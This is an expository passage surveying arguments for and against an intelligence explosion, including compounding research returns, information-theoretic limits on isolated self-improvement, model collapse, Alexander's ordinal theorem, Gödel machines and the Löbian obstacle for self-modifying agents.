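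Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He suggests that Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence about a long series of improvements, because Turing worked at the start of a field, when one good idea could lead to large advances, and the thesis requires the tenth round of improvement to yield as much as the first.

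According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Without the proportionality thesis, Good's argument supports only the claim that the quantity can grow.

### When improvements compound

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the gains as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much further improvement a machine gets by putting its improved intelligence back into research. Like Turing, he uses a nuclear reactor only as an illustration. The reaction fades if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1.

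As an example of poor returns, he considers an AI whose gain is the natural logarithm of the work it invests. A million units of work yield a gain of about 13.8. If the AI adds that gain to the original million and invests the total, its gain rises by only about 0.00001.

The speed of growth depends on delay as well as *k*. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

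*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* applies a similar idea to AI research. A small improvement in AI has two opposite effects on the speed of further progress. It makes research more productive, and it uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next is harder. Progress compounds if the first effect is larger. The paper measures the balance with a recursive reproduction number:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

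Here *a* is the proportional rise in research productivity that a small improvement could bring, χ is the fraction of that rise that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system, and σ is the proportional fall in productivity as further progress gets harder. Suppose an improvement could make research 6% more productive, half of that gain survives, and the next improvement is 2% harder to find. Then the reproduction number is 3%/2%, or 1.5, and the effects of the improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If the next improvement is 4% harder to find, the number is 0.75 and the effects fade.

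Progress can continue when the reproduction number is below 1, because people still do research. In this simple model, hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress is poor evidence that AI's improvements to itself are compounding. A system that has just passed 1 may also look ordinary for some time. The delay before an improvement reaches the next system limits the speed too. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effects of an improvement take at least about ten months to double, however many researchers there are.

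The number can also fall again. If an approach to AI has a limit, discoveries become very hard to make near it, and the number drops below 1 until somebody finds a new approach. A burst of compounding improvement can therefore end well short of any ultimate limit on intelligence. The results of the paper's simulations depend heavily on the inputs. In one, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. In another, the number stays below 1 throughout, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ directly.

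The same model handles the problem of communities better than Good's argument does. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published results. Neither can sustain compounding improvement alone, but together their reproduction number is 1.2, so the self-improving system is the pair of laboratories.

### Whether research gets harder

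Economists have some evidence about how fast research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that the number of researchers was rising substantially while their productivity fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), the productivity of semiconductor research fell by about 6.8% a year, or by half roughly every ten years.

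A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to the word "harder". Chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, so each doubling now added tens of millions of times as much density as the first ones did, and unsurprisingly took more people. The objection is fair about the wording, but a compounding process keeps up its percentage gains, so the percentage is the right measure here.

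Together, these figures give a rough idea of σ. If 25 doublings made the next one 18 times as hard, each made it about 12% harder. That figure already includes any help the engineers got from better computers, which they had used to design chips all along. The feedback from chips to chip design was therefore too weak to sustain the pace by itself, and the industry kept going by hiring. Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth generally comes about this way, with large increases in research effort making up for falling productivity.

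This counts against the idea that improvement compounds automatically, but it does not show that AI research will slow to a stop. Intel could not make more engineers by making better chips. If the engineers were programs, doubling the density of chips might let a company run nearly twice as many of them on the same area of silicon, a much larger gain than 12%. However, twice as many researchers may not do twice as much research, especially if they all have to wait for the same factories and experiments.

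### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) answers him passage by passage. In the passages it quotes, Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its setting. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had few chances to use their talents. He argues that most of our problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions, so it is civilisation that improves itself. He thinks that no individual human can build an AI more intelligent than themselves, and that no individual AI will be able to either. He adds that civilisation has long been improving itself, and that bottlenecks have kept its progress roughly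 linear.

Chollet supports the first point with the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the world we live in contains only some of those problems, and that they have a great deal of structure. He compares ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the tosses, and after *M* heads and *N* tails it gives heads a probability of

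$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

A simple rule that estimates the chance of heads from past tosses gives about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can estimate the bias of any coin, but if the tosses repeat the sequence heads, tails, tails, it never detects the pattern, while a person soon does. The person is a more general predictor than the rule in any world with patterns to find. So one system can be more generally intelligent than another without being good at every conceivable problem.

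Yudkowsky's other main reply is that many of Chollet's arguments would also prove that humans can't be much more intelligent than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket is no evidence about whether humans can. The failure of the most intelligent people to take over the world is likewise weak evidence about machines, because all human brains have nearly the same design.

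These replies work well against the claim that an explosion is impossible, which is all Yudkowsky set out to answer. They are less convincing about civilisation. He points out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, and that the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play Go better than any human, despite the knowledge of the game that people had built up over centuries. He asks what makes building an AI different. One plausible answer is that Go has exact rules, so a program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, whereas testing an idea about AI can require an expensive training run. Building a computer is also easier to divide among thousands of people than choosing a chess move is.

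Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about the record of progress. Chollet says that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent science and blames human bureaucracy, but he cites the growth of world GDP as evidence against the claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially. Bloom and colleagues' findings suggest that each is partly right. An economy can grow exponentially while its research gets harder, as long as it keeps adding researchers. Neither GDP nor the history of physics shows what would happen if the researchers got better. Yudkowsky guesses that speeding them up a thousandfold might speed up AI progress fiftyfold.

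The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals had a great influence on history. But he thought scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientific results help produce further results. Quantum physics, for example, helps people build computers, which help them do physics. He also thought that simulating a large, fast population of even average humans would speed up discovery. If Barak is right, Chollet could be correct that civilisation is what improves but wrong that it will keep improving slowly.

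### Hall's threshold

An older objection appeals to experience. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long they try. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, calls this the argument from animals and notes that it extends to people, who also learn fast in childhood and then level off. Early AI programs meant to improve themselves also leveled off after early progress. After decades of such failures, many researchers came to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

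Hall answers that there may be a threshold, which he calls universality, above which a system can improve itself without limit. Animals and early programs would then fail because they are below it, and their failure would not be evidence about systems above it. He distinguishes unlimited self-improvement from the ability to build an equal. People might create a machine as intelligent as themselves, and it might do the same, without either being able to create anything more intelligent.

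Hall's evidence for a threshold was partly the gap between humans and their relatives. Humans have nearly the same genes as chimpanzees but have spread over the whole planet, largely through technology. Neanderthals had larger brains than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, according to an account Hall warned was out of date. He found the scientific community more persuasive as evidence. An individual scientist has a limited memory, grows old and can get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking, but others come along who think differently, and some of them turn out to be right. Hall saw no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn.

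Hall concluded that the average person may fall just below the threshold and that the scientific community is above it. An explosion would therefore need a community of AIs, each as able as a research scientist, and would come more slowly than people expect when they imagine a single machine. This fits the objection that communities build machines, and explains why a long run of failures could end. But the scientific community is Hall's only clear example of a universal system, and we cannot tell from four centuries of modern science that it will never run out of discoveries it can make. A universal system could also keep improving for ever but more and more slowly, taking hundreds of generations to double its ability.

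## What information theory rules out

Hall's one clear example of a system that keeps improving is science, which constantly takes in new observations. A machine that improves itself in isolation takes in none, and information theory sets exact limits on what it can add to its starting data by computing. Bigelow appealed to one of these limits when he told Ashby that randomness adds no information. No machine can break these limits, because they are theorems, but they restrict intelligence much less than they first seem to.

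### Two limits on computation

Suppose someone hides a coin under one of eight cups. Finding it takes log₂ 8, or 3, bits of information. If a reliable witness says the coin is under one of the four cups on the left, that supplies 1 bit, and no amount of reasoning about the witness's words will supply the other two.

The general form of this is the data-processing inequality. Let *M* be an unknown fact, *D* the available data and *Y* whatever a program computes from the data. Then

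$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D),$$

where *I*(*M*;*D*) is the average number of bits by which seeing *D* reduces uncertainty about *M*. The program may also toss coins, as long as the tosses have nothing to do with *M*. So if a model learns about a distant star only from text that an earlier model wrote, it can't end up with more information about the star than the earlier model had.

Kolmogorov complexity, the *K* in Legg and Hutter's formula, measures the information in a single object, such as a text or a program. *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A million binary digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, since fewer than one such record in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself. Computation adds little here too.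 If *f* is a procedure that turns *x* into something else, then

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

because the shortest program for *x*, followed by *f*, prints the result. The constant *c* depends only on the programming language.

### A long line of successors

Matt Mahoney, who works on data compression, applied this to recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent without any outside test of fitness or outside information about how to improve.

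In 2010 he argued that such a series gains almost no complexity. Suppose a deterministic program P₀ prints a successor P₁, which prints P₂, and so on. To reproduce the *n*th successor, one needs only P₀, a short loop that runs each output as the next program, and the number *n*, so that the loop knows when to stop. Writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends:

$$K(P_n) \le K(P_0) + \log_2 n + 2\log_2 \log_2 n + c$$

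After a trillion generations, the two logarithmic terms come to about 50 bits, roughly the size of a six-letter word in a text file. In the mailing-list thread *A model of RSI*, a reader objected that one of Mahoney's programs only gives the illusion of "rewriting itself", because program and data are not substantially different. This objection also helps explain why the bound holds, since the whole series is one fixed program working on changing data.

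The bound no longer applies once the series receives outside input. A million bits of measurements can raise a successor's complexity by up to a million bits, and so can a million coin tosses, although the successor learns nothing from the tosses.

### Chess and shuffled cards

None of this limits how well the last program in the series plays chess. The rules fit on a page, and a short program could follow every legal line of play to its end and work backwards to the best move in each position. It would play perfectly, and its Kolmogorov complexity would be only slightly greater than that of the rules, but no computer could finish the search. A weak player who knows the rules already has all the information that perfect play requires and lacks only the computation.

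Someone trying to name the top card of a shuffled deck has the opposite problem. However well they calculate, they can't work out the card from what they know, so they have to look.

Mathematics is like chess in this respect. A short program that lists every valid proof in order of length would eventually print a proof of Fermat's last theorem, so in Kolmogorov's sense the proof adds almost nothing to the axioms and the statement of the theorem. Mathematicians still needed more than 350 years to find one. AI research probably includes both questions of this kind and questions that need outside information. Whether a rewritten program gives the same results in half the time follows from its code, but how well a new model understands spoken Portuguese depends on facts about Portuguese speakers.

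Part of the confusion comes from the word "complexity". Yudkowsky warns in *Complexity and Intelligence* that the word suggests a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears, whereas *K* is only the length of a program. A commenter on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* reduced the objection to the claim that a machine can only build machines it could already simulate, so there is no point in building them, and answered that the finished machine may run much faster than the simulation. Mahoney had also seen the difficulty, and asked in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement* whether a simpler program could make up for lesser knowledge with brute-force computation. It can in principle for chess, but not for the shuffled deck.

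### Information for learners with limited computing power

Standard information theory does not distinguish between having an answer in the data and being able to get it out. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, illustrates the difference with a list of *n* positions, exactly one of which contains a 1. The complete list identifies that position, so it holds log₂ *n* bits about it. A learner with time to inspect only *b* positions gets, on average,

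$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2 (n-b) \text{ bits.}$$

If a list contains a single 1 that is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 positions, the list holds 10 bits of information. A learner who checks half the positions finds the 1 half the time and otherwise narrows it down to the other 512, so it learns 5.5 bits on average. If a faster computer lets the learner check every position, it learns all 10 bits from the same list.

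*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proposes a measure for learners of this kind. It starts with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned without human games, using only the rules and a learning algorithm, which take little space to describe. Its weights ended up holding megabytes of strategy, yet by the standard measures of information it had learned almost nothing.

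Their definition allows only programs that run within a time limit *T*. Among these, it picks the program *P* that gives the shortest total description of the data *X*, counting both the program and whatever the program fails to predict:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^{*}|$$

The length of the winning program, S_T, is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure a learner with that much time can extract. The remainder counts as random for that learner. A thousand coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and about a thousand bits of randomness. A sequence of alternating 0s and 1s has very little of either.

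Under this definition, computation can create information. A good random-number generator stretches a secret number of, say, 100 bits into a million digits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time needs only about 100 bits to describe them, but one with limited time needs nearly a million. This adds only randomness, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to learn something.

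Finzi and colleagues looked for structure by training language models on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at each step based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify any one of them. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, they soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computing power, and learned a great deal of structure. The three programs were equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but their data differed greatly in how much a model could learn from it.

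The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large set of online chess games, putting the final position either after the moves or before them. Both orders contain the same information. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and models trained to do it made worse predictions but learned more structure. The difference disappeared when the models had little computing power, presumably because they learned only superficial patterns either way.

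These experiments show how a system can learn from data that a simple program generates, but they do not show that it becomes more intelligent. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. Their proofs also guarantee only a small amount of epiplexity, which grows with the logarithm of the length of the data, so the evidence for larger amounts comes from estimates based on training runs. In general, an isolated machine that is trying to improve itself can still learn whatever follows from what it already has, but this takes computing time.

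### How complex a general predictor must be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a limit on predictors that holds however much computing time they have. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal method that quickly learns any sequence a computer can generate, but no computer can run it. Legg asked whether a simple program could come close.

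For any predictor *p*, one can write a program that runs *p*, sees which bit it expects and prints the other one, over and over. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong. But the sequence is simple, because the program that prints it consists of *p* and a few extra instructions. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. It follows that if a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

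$$K(p) \ge n - c.$$

Guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem. The program can find the bit to which *p* assigns the lower probability and print it, so *p* does no better than a coin toss.

Legg also showed that a predictor need not be much more complex than the sequences it predicts. A program of about *n* bits, plus a few times log₂ *n*, can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the data so far. Even for *n* = 100 there are about 2¹⁰¹ of these programs, which is too many to run in practice.

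Legg's theorem and Mahoney's bound together limit what an isolated series of machines can learn. Suppose the first machine has a complexity of a billion bits. After a trillion generations, its descendant has at most about 50 bits more, apart from fixed constants. It therefore can't learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1.1 billion bits, however long it runs and however much of each sequence it sees.

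This is the only result here that directly limits general ability, but it is less restrictive than it sounds. The sequence that defeats a predictor has to be built around a copy of that predictor, and most of what a machine needs to predict isn't built that way. A simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that looks for repetition can learn a random string of a billion bits repeated forever, although the string is far more complex than the predictor. The first machine in a series may also be so far below its ceiling that its successors could improve enormously before reaching it. Building outside data into a successor raises the ceiling, although the extra complexity is necessary for greater generality, not sufficient.

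### Learning from one's own output

Zenil's main argument is about what happens when a model learns only to imitate itself. Let *Q* be the distribution of a model's outputs, and let *R* be the distribution of a successor trained on unlimited samples from *Q*. Ordinary language-model training lowers the successor's average loss, which is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\left[-\log R(X)\right] = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R).$$

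The first term, the entropy of *Q*, does not depend on the successor. The last term measures how far *R* is from *Q* and is zero only when they are identical, so the best possible successor by this standard is an exact copy.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A successor trained on its answers has an average loss of 0.88 bits per answer if it copies these proportions, and 2.37 bits if it is right 90% of the time. Training would push the more accurate successor back towards 30%, because nothing in the procedure favours the right answer.

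A verifier changes this. If 30 of a model's 100 answers are right, and the verifier keeps all of those but discards nine out of ten wrong ones, 30 right answers and 7 wrong ones remain. A successor that imitates them is right 81% of the time, and after another round this rises to 98%. Zenil therefore counts such filtering as part of the learning system. The filter can only make an answer more common if the model already gives it sometimes.

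Imitating a system from a limited number of samples is worse than copying it, because diversity tends to be lost. Zenil measures diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation learns only the frequencies in *N* samples from the previous one, expected diversity falls by a fraction 1/*N* per generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, it falls to about 37% of its original value after 1,000 generations. This is an exact result for a simple resampling process, not for the training of real neural networks, where experiments on model collapse have had mixed results.

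An early version of Zenil's paper went further, presenting a proof that a model must degenerate if the share of outside data in its training shrinks towards zero, and that every closed round removes at least a fixed amount of diversity. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (April 2026) spread this stronger conclusion. The current version of Zenil's paper withdraws both claims as too strong, and its mathematics shows why the first was wrong.

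In that model, *P* is the correct distribution, and each generation mixes it with the previous generation's distribution, giving *P* a weight α:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

Every round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the outside weight is always 0.1, then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the initial error is left after 20 rounds. With weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the outside share shrinks towards zero, but the error still vanishes:

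$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \cdots \times \tfrac{t}{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{t+1}$$

With weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the outside share shrinks too fast, and half of the initial error remains for ever.

| Rounds | Error left, weight always 0.1 | Error left, weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Error left, weights 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 75% |
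| 5 | 59% | 17% | 58% |
| 20 | 12% | 4.8% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 50.5% |

The outcome depends on whether the weights add up to infinity, which they can do even as they shrink. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never passes 0.65. Even complete success in this model only brings the system to *P*. If *P* is the distribution of human writing, the system ends up imitating human writers perfectly, but it is no more intelligent than they are.

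Zenil's experiments use a set of 11,250 short programs, each of which prints a sequence of 0s and 1s. A learner sees the first eight bits from one of 48 hidden programs and must predict how the sequence continues. In the closed version, the learner adds its own prediction to its evidence in each of 14 rounds, and ends up predicting 53.8% of the next 64 bits correctly, hardly better than chance. When it instead receives one true bit per round from a random position, it gets 99.0% right. When it chooses the position on which its best candidate programs disagree most, it gets 100% right and finds the hidden program in about five rounds on average instead of seven. All three learners fit the evidence they had accepted perfectly, so the closed learner could not tell from that fit whether it was improving.

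The comparison illustrates the point more than it tests it. Picking one program out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits, which 14 well-chosen true bits can supply but the learner's own guesses cannot. It is more interesting that choosing good questions helped, because a more intelligent system might also choose better questions and so collect better evidence.

### What remains in dispute

Finzi and colleagues argue that training of this kind can do more than match a distribution, contrary to a common view. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with simple rules. A learner that lacks the compute to simulate every step can predict the grid by learning about the objects that form and move across it, none of which appear in the rules. The learner's model then has more structure than the program that generated its data.

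The two positions are compatible if the successor copies what the old model does in one step, since it then has nothing to learn. But if the old model first spends a long time searching, the successor can learn to produce the search's results faster. Samuel's checkers program improved this way, but it relied on its fixed rule about pieces, which supports Zenil's claim that a loop needs a criterion that its own predictions don't set.

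Researchers also disagree about whether language models already approximate Solomonoff's ideal method, which gives shorter programs more weight. Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei argue that lowering a model's loss brings it closer to this ideal. Zenil accepts their construction but denies that low loss alone guarantees the result. In his tests of 26 models on simple sequences of three digits, a reference mixture of programs never fell more than 3.32 bits behind a standard code. The best language model fell 4.5 bits behind on its worst sequence, and the median model fell 36.5 bits behind. In these tests, the models read bare digits in an unusual format, and some of the other results changed when spaces separated the digits.

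Zenil says that a system would refute his thesis if it kept improving across changing domains using only its own output, with no independent evaluation and nothing that builds and tests explanations. This condition is hard to meet because nearly any successful system contains some test or rule that could be called independent evaluation. The thesis is also weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the "symbolic model synthesis" it requires need not involve separate symbolic software. A language model that builds explanations, tests them and keeps the ones that survive would qualify.

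Self-play, proof checking and timing a program all satisfy Zenil's requirement, even if the machine produces every game, proof or program, because the test stays the same while the machine changes. An intelligence explosion would probably also require better tests, because a machine working on unfamiliar problems has to decide what counts as a solution. Zenil suggests that keeping those tests independent of the machine may become harder than thinking of changes to try.

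## What logic says about a maker that must understand its successor

A machine that relies on tests can accept a bad successor that happens to pass them. A more cautious machine might accept only a successor that it fully understands and can prove is an improvement. Logic limits what such a machine can make, and in one precise sense its successors must know less than it does.

### Alexander's theorem

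The mathematician Samuel Allen Alexander proved this for idealised machines. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives the full formal proof, and *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a simpler version. His agents are computer programs that run in an empty room and do nothing but list everything they know, for ever. They never run out of time or memory, and they draw every logical conclusion from what they know. An agent is truthful if everything on its list is true.

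To compare agents, Alexander needed a mathematical counterpart of a machine that makes machines that make machines, so he considered programs that print other programs. A program is a *notation* if everything it prints is also a notation. The definition isn't circular, because programs that print nothing qualify automatically and all other notations are built up from them. A program that prints a copy of itself can't be built up this way, so it isn't a notation.

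Each notation's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of everything it prints. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

| Program | What it prints | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | The program of rank 0 | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | The program of rank 1 | 2 |
| A loop that starts with End and keeps wrapping another Print around it | A program of every finite rank | ω |
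| Print(the loop) | The program of rank ω | ω + 1 |

Adding one more Print is easy, but no finite number of additions reaches ω. Reaching it requires noticing the pattern and writing the loop. Starting the same loop from the program of rank ω gives ω·2, and generalising over loops of this kind gives ω². Alexander conjectures that each such jump takes more intelligence than the last, so he scores an agent by the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program it knows to be a notation. An agent that recognised only the first three programs in the table would score 3. No agent recognises every notation, because a program that listed exactly the notations would itself be a notation, and its rank would have to be greater than itself.

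Suppose a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. Alexander proves that X has a higher score than Y.

1. X writes a program P that runs Y's code and prints every program that Y ever lists as a notation. X only has to paste Y's code into P and never has to run it.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
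3. By definition, P is then a notation too, and X knows this.
4. P's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every notation Y knows, which is exactly Y's score.
5. X's score is greater than the rank of every notation X knows, including P, so it is greater than Y's score.

For example, if Y recognised only the programs of ranks 0, 1 and 2, P would have rank 3 and X would score at least 4.

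A more familiar case is a mathematician who writes a program to list everything that follows from the usual axioms of set theory. If she knows that the axioms are true, she also knows that they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that the program can never prove this unless the axioms contradict each other. So she knows something the program will never list, even if it proves more theorems in a day than she could in a lifetime.

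The theorem also rules out an infinite series of truthful agents in which each creates the next while knowing its code and its truthfulness. The reason is that ordinals can't decrease forever. From ω, for example, the first step down lands on a finite number, and only finitely many steps can follow. This holds whether or not the score measures intelligence. In 2019 Alexander concluded that an intelligence explosion, if not impossible, is "not a foregone conclusion" of sufficiently advanced AI.

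An agent that prints a copy of itself is not a counterexample. The logician William Reinhardt showed that an idealised agent of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. If it knows its code, it can make the copy, but it can't know that the copy is truthful.

### Ways round the theorem

Alexander says that the score covers only mathematical knowledge. An agent could be good at solving problems but poor at naming ordinals. The child may also be so much faster than its parent that the parent could never simulate it in practice. Alexander accepts that descendants may therefore seem more capable for a while, even as their knowledge shrinks. He compares this to a mathematical game in which a hydra grows new heads whenever the player cuts one off, but always dies if the player keeps cutting.

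For real machines, speed may matter more than the score. An agent that already knew everything that follows from its knowledge would gain nothing from computation, but AlphaZero got all its strength at chess from computation. Turing rejected the same idealisation in his reply to Lovelace.

A child can also learn from the world after its creation. Alexander replies that at any moment the child has made only finitely many observations, and somebody could tell the parent what they were, which would put the parent ahead again. But a child that has spent a year doing experiments can still know more than a parent that hasn't been told the results.

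Two parents can also avoid this limit if each writes half of the child's code and keeps it secret from the other. Neither then knows the whole code, so the proof doesn't apply to either. Alexander likens this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. He suggests that AI systems might need to collaborate to have lasting lines of descendants, and that people could limit the danger by making only one system. Secrecy removes a reason to think that the child must score lower, but it doesn't make the child more intelligent. If one agent created both parents, that grandparent could probably work out the child's code and vouch for it, and would then score higher than the child.

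The assumption about truthfulness fails for language models. Their makers have the complete code, including every weight, but don't know that the models are truthful, and the models do assert falsehoods. Alexander argues that anyone designing a highly intelligent machine would make sure it believed no mathematical falsehoods. But a designer can try to make a machine truthful without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. Alexander's theorem also implies that if a truthful successor scores at least as high as its maker, and the maker has the successor's code, then the maker can't know that the successor is truthful.

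### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that changes itself only when it has proved that the change will help. *Gödel Machines*, a technical report first issued in 2003, describes a program with two parts. One part works on the problems the machine has to solve, while the other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, what the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that a program can contain such a description of itself without circularity.

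The machine looks for a rewrite of its code together with a proof that

$$U(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > U(\text{keep searching}),$$

where *U* is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. As soon as it finds a proof, it switches. The rewrite may change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side matters because the machine isn't just comparing the rewrite with its present code. Suppose it solves one problem an hour and has 400 hours left. One possible rewrite takes 10 hours to install, doubles its speed and deletes the proof searcher. The machine would then solve 780 problems instead of 400. But suppose that another 50 hours of searching would turn up a rewrite that takes just as long to install and triples its speed. Waiting for that one would give

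$$50 + 3 \times 340 = 1{,}070 \text{ problems},$$

so the machine could not prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite that the machine does carry out globally optimal, because the machine has already proved that waiting for a better one would not pay.

This is recursive self-improvement in a strict sense, since the proof covers the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. An earlier universal problem solver by Marcus Hutter had a fixed proof searcher. It was only a small constant factor slower than the fastest method it could prove correct, but searching for that proof added a fixed amount of time that could be enormous. A Gödel machine can in principle shorten such a search by rewriting its searcher, if it can prove that the change is worthwhile.

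The guarantee holds only if the axioms are consistent and describe the machine's world correctly. The machine may also never find a proof, and then it never improves. For most changes an engineer would want to try, such as training a network on different data, nobody knows how to prove in advance that the change will help over a machine's whole life. The example above was easy only because its setup specified what further searching would find.

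*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, also by Schmidhuber, claims that if there is no provably useful way to rewrite the machine, "then humans will not find one either". That is true only if humans also need a proof before they accept a rewrite. An engineer can try a rewrite and keep it because it works, without ever being able to prove that it would.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

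A machine that relies on proofs also has trouble approving a successor that relies on them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) considered agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which then approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

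Suppose a parent reasons in a mathematical theory *T* and takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The parent doesn't know which actions the successor will take, so it needs a general reason to trust the successor's proofs. For any action *b*, it needs to know that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves that } b \text{ is safe, then } b \text{ is safe.}$$

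Löb showed that a consistent theory *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ, even though the statement seems obvious to anyone who trusts *T*. The parent can therefore approve the successor only if it can separately prove that each action the successor might take is safe. That defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs its parent hasn't found.

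Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Adding the assumption that φ is false gives a larger theory, which can prove that *T* does not prove φ. But if *T* does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to *T* causes no contradiction, so the larger theory can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the larger theory is therefore inconsistent. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, *T* proves φ.

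One workaround is to give the parent a stronger theory. Let *T*₁ be *T* with the added assumption that whatever *T* proves is true. A parent that reasons in *T*₁ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*, but that successor can't approve another that also reasons in *T*. Repeating the strengthening a hundred times allows a line of a hundred successors, each with a weaker theory than the one before. Alexander's theorem shows the same pattern, though his proof doesn't use Gödel's methods. Logicians have constructed infinite sequences of theories that get weaker at every step, but Alexander notes that these constructions work only in languages weaker than the one his agents use.

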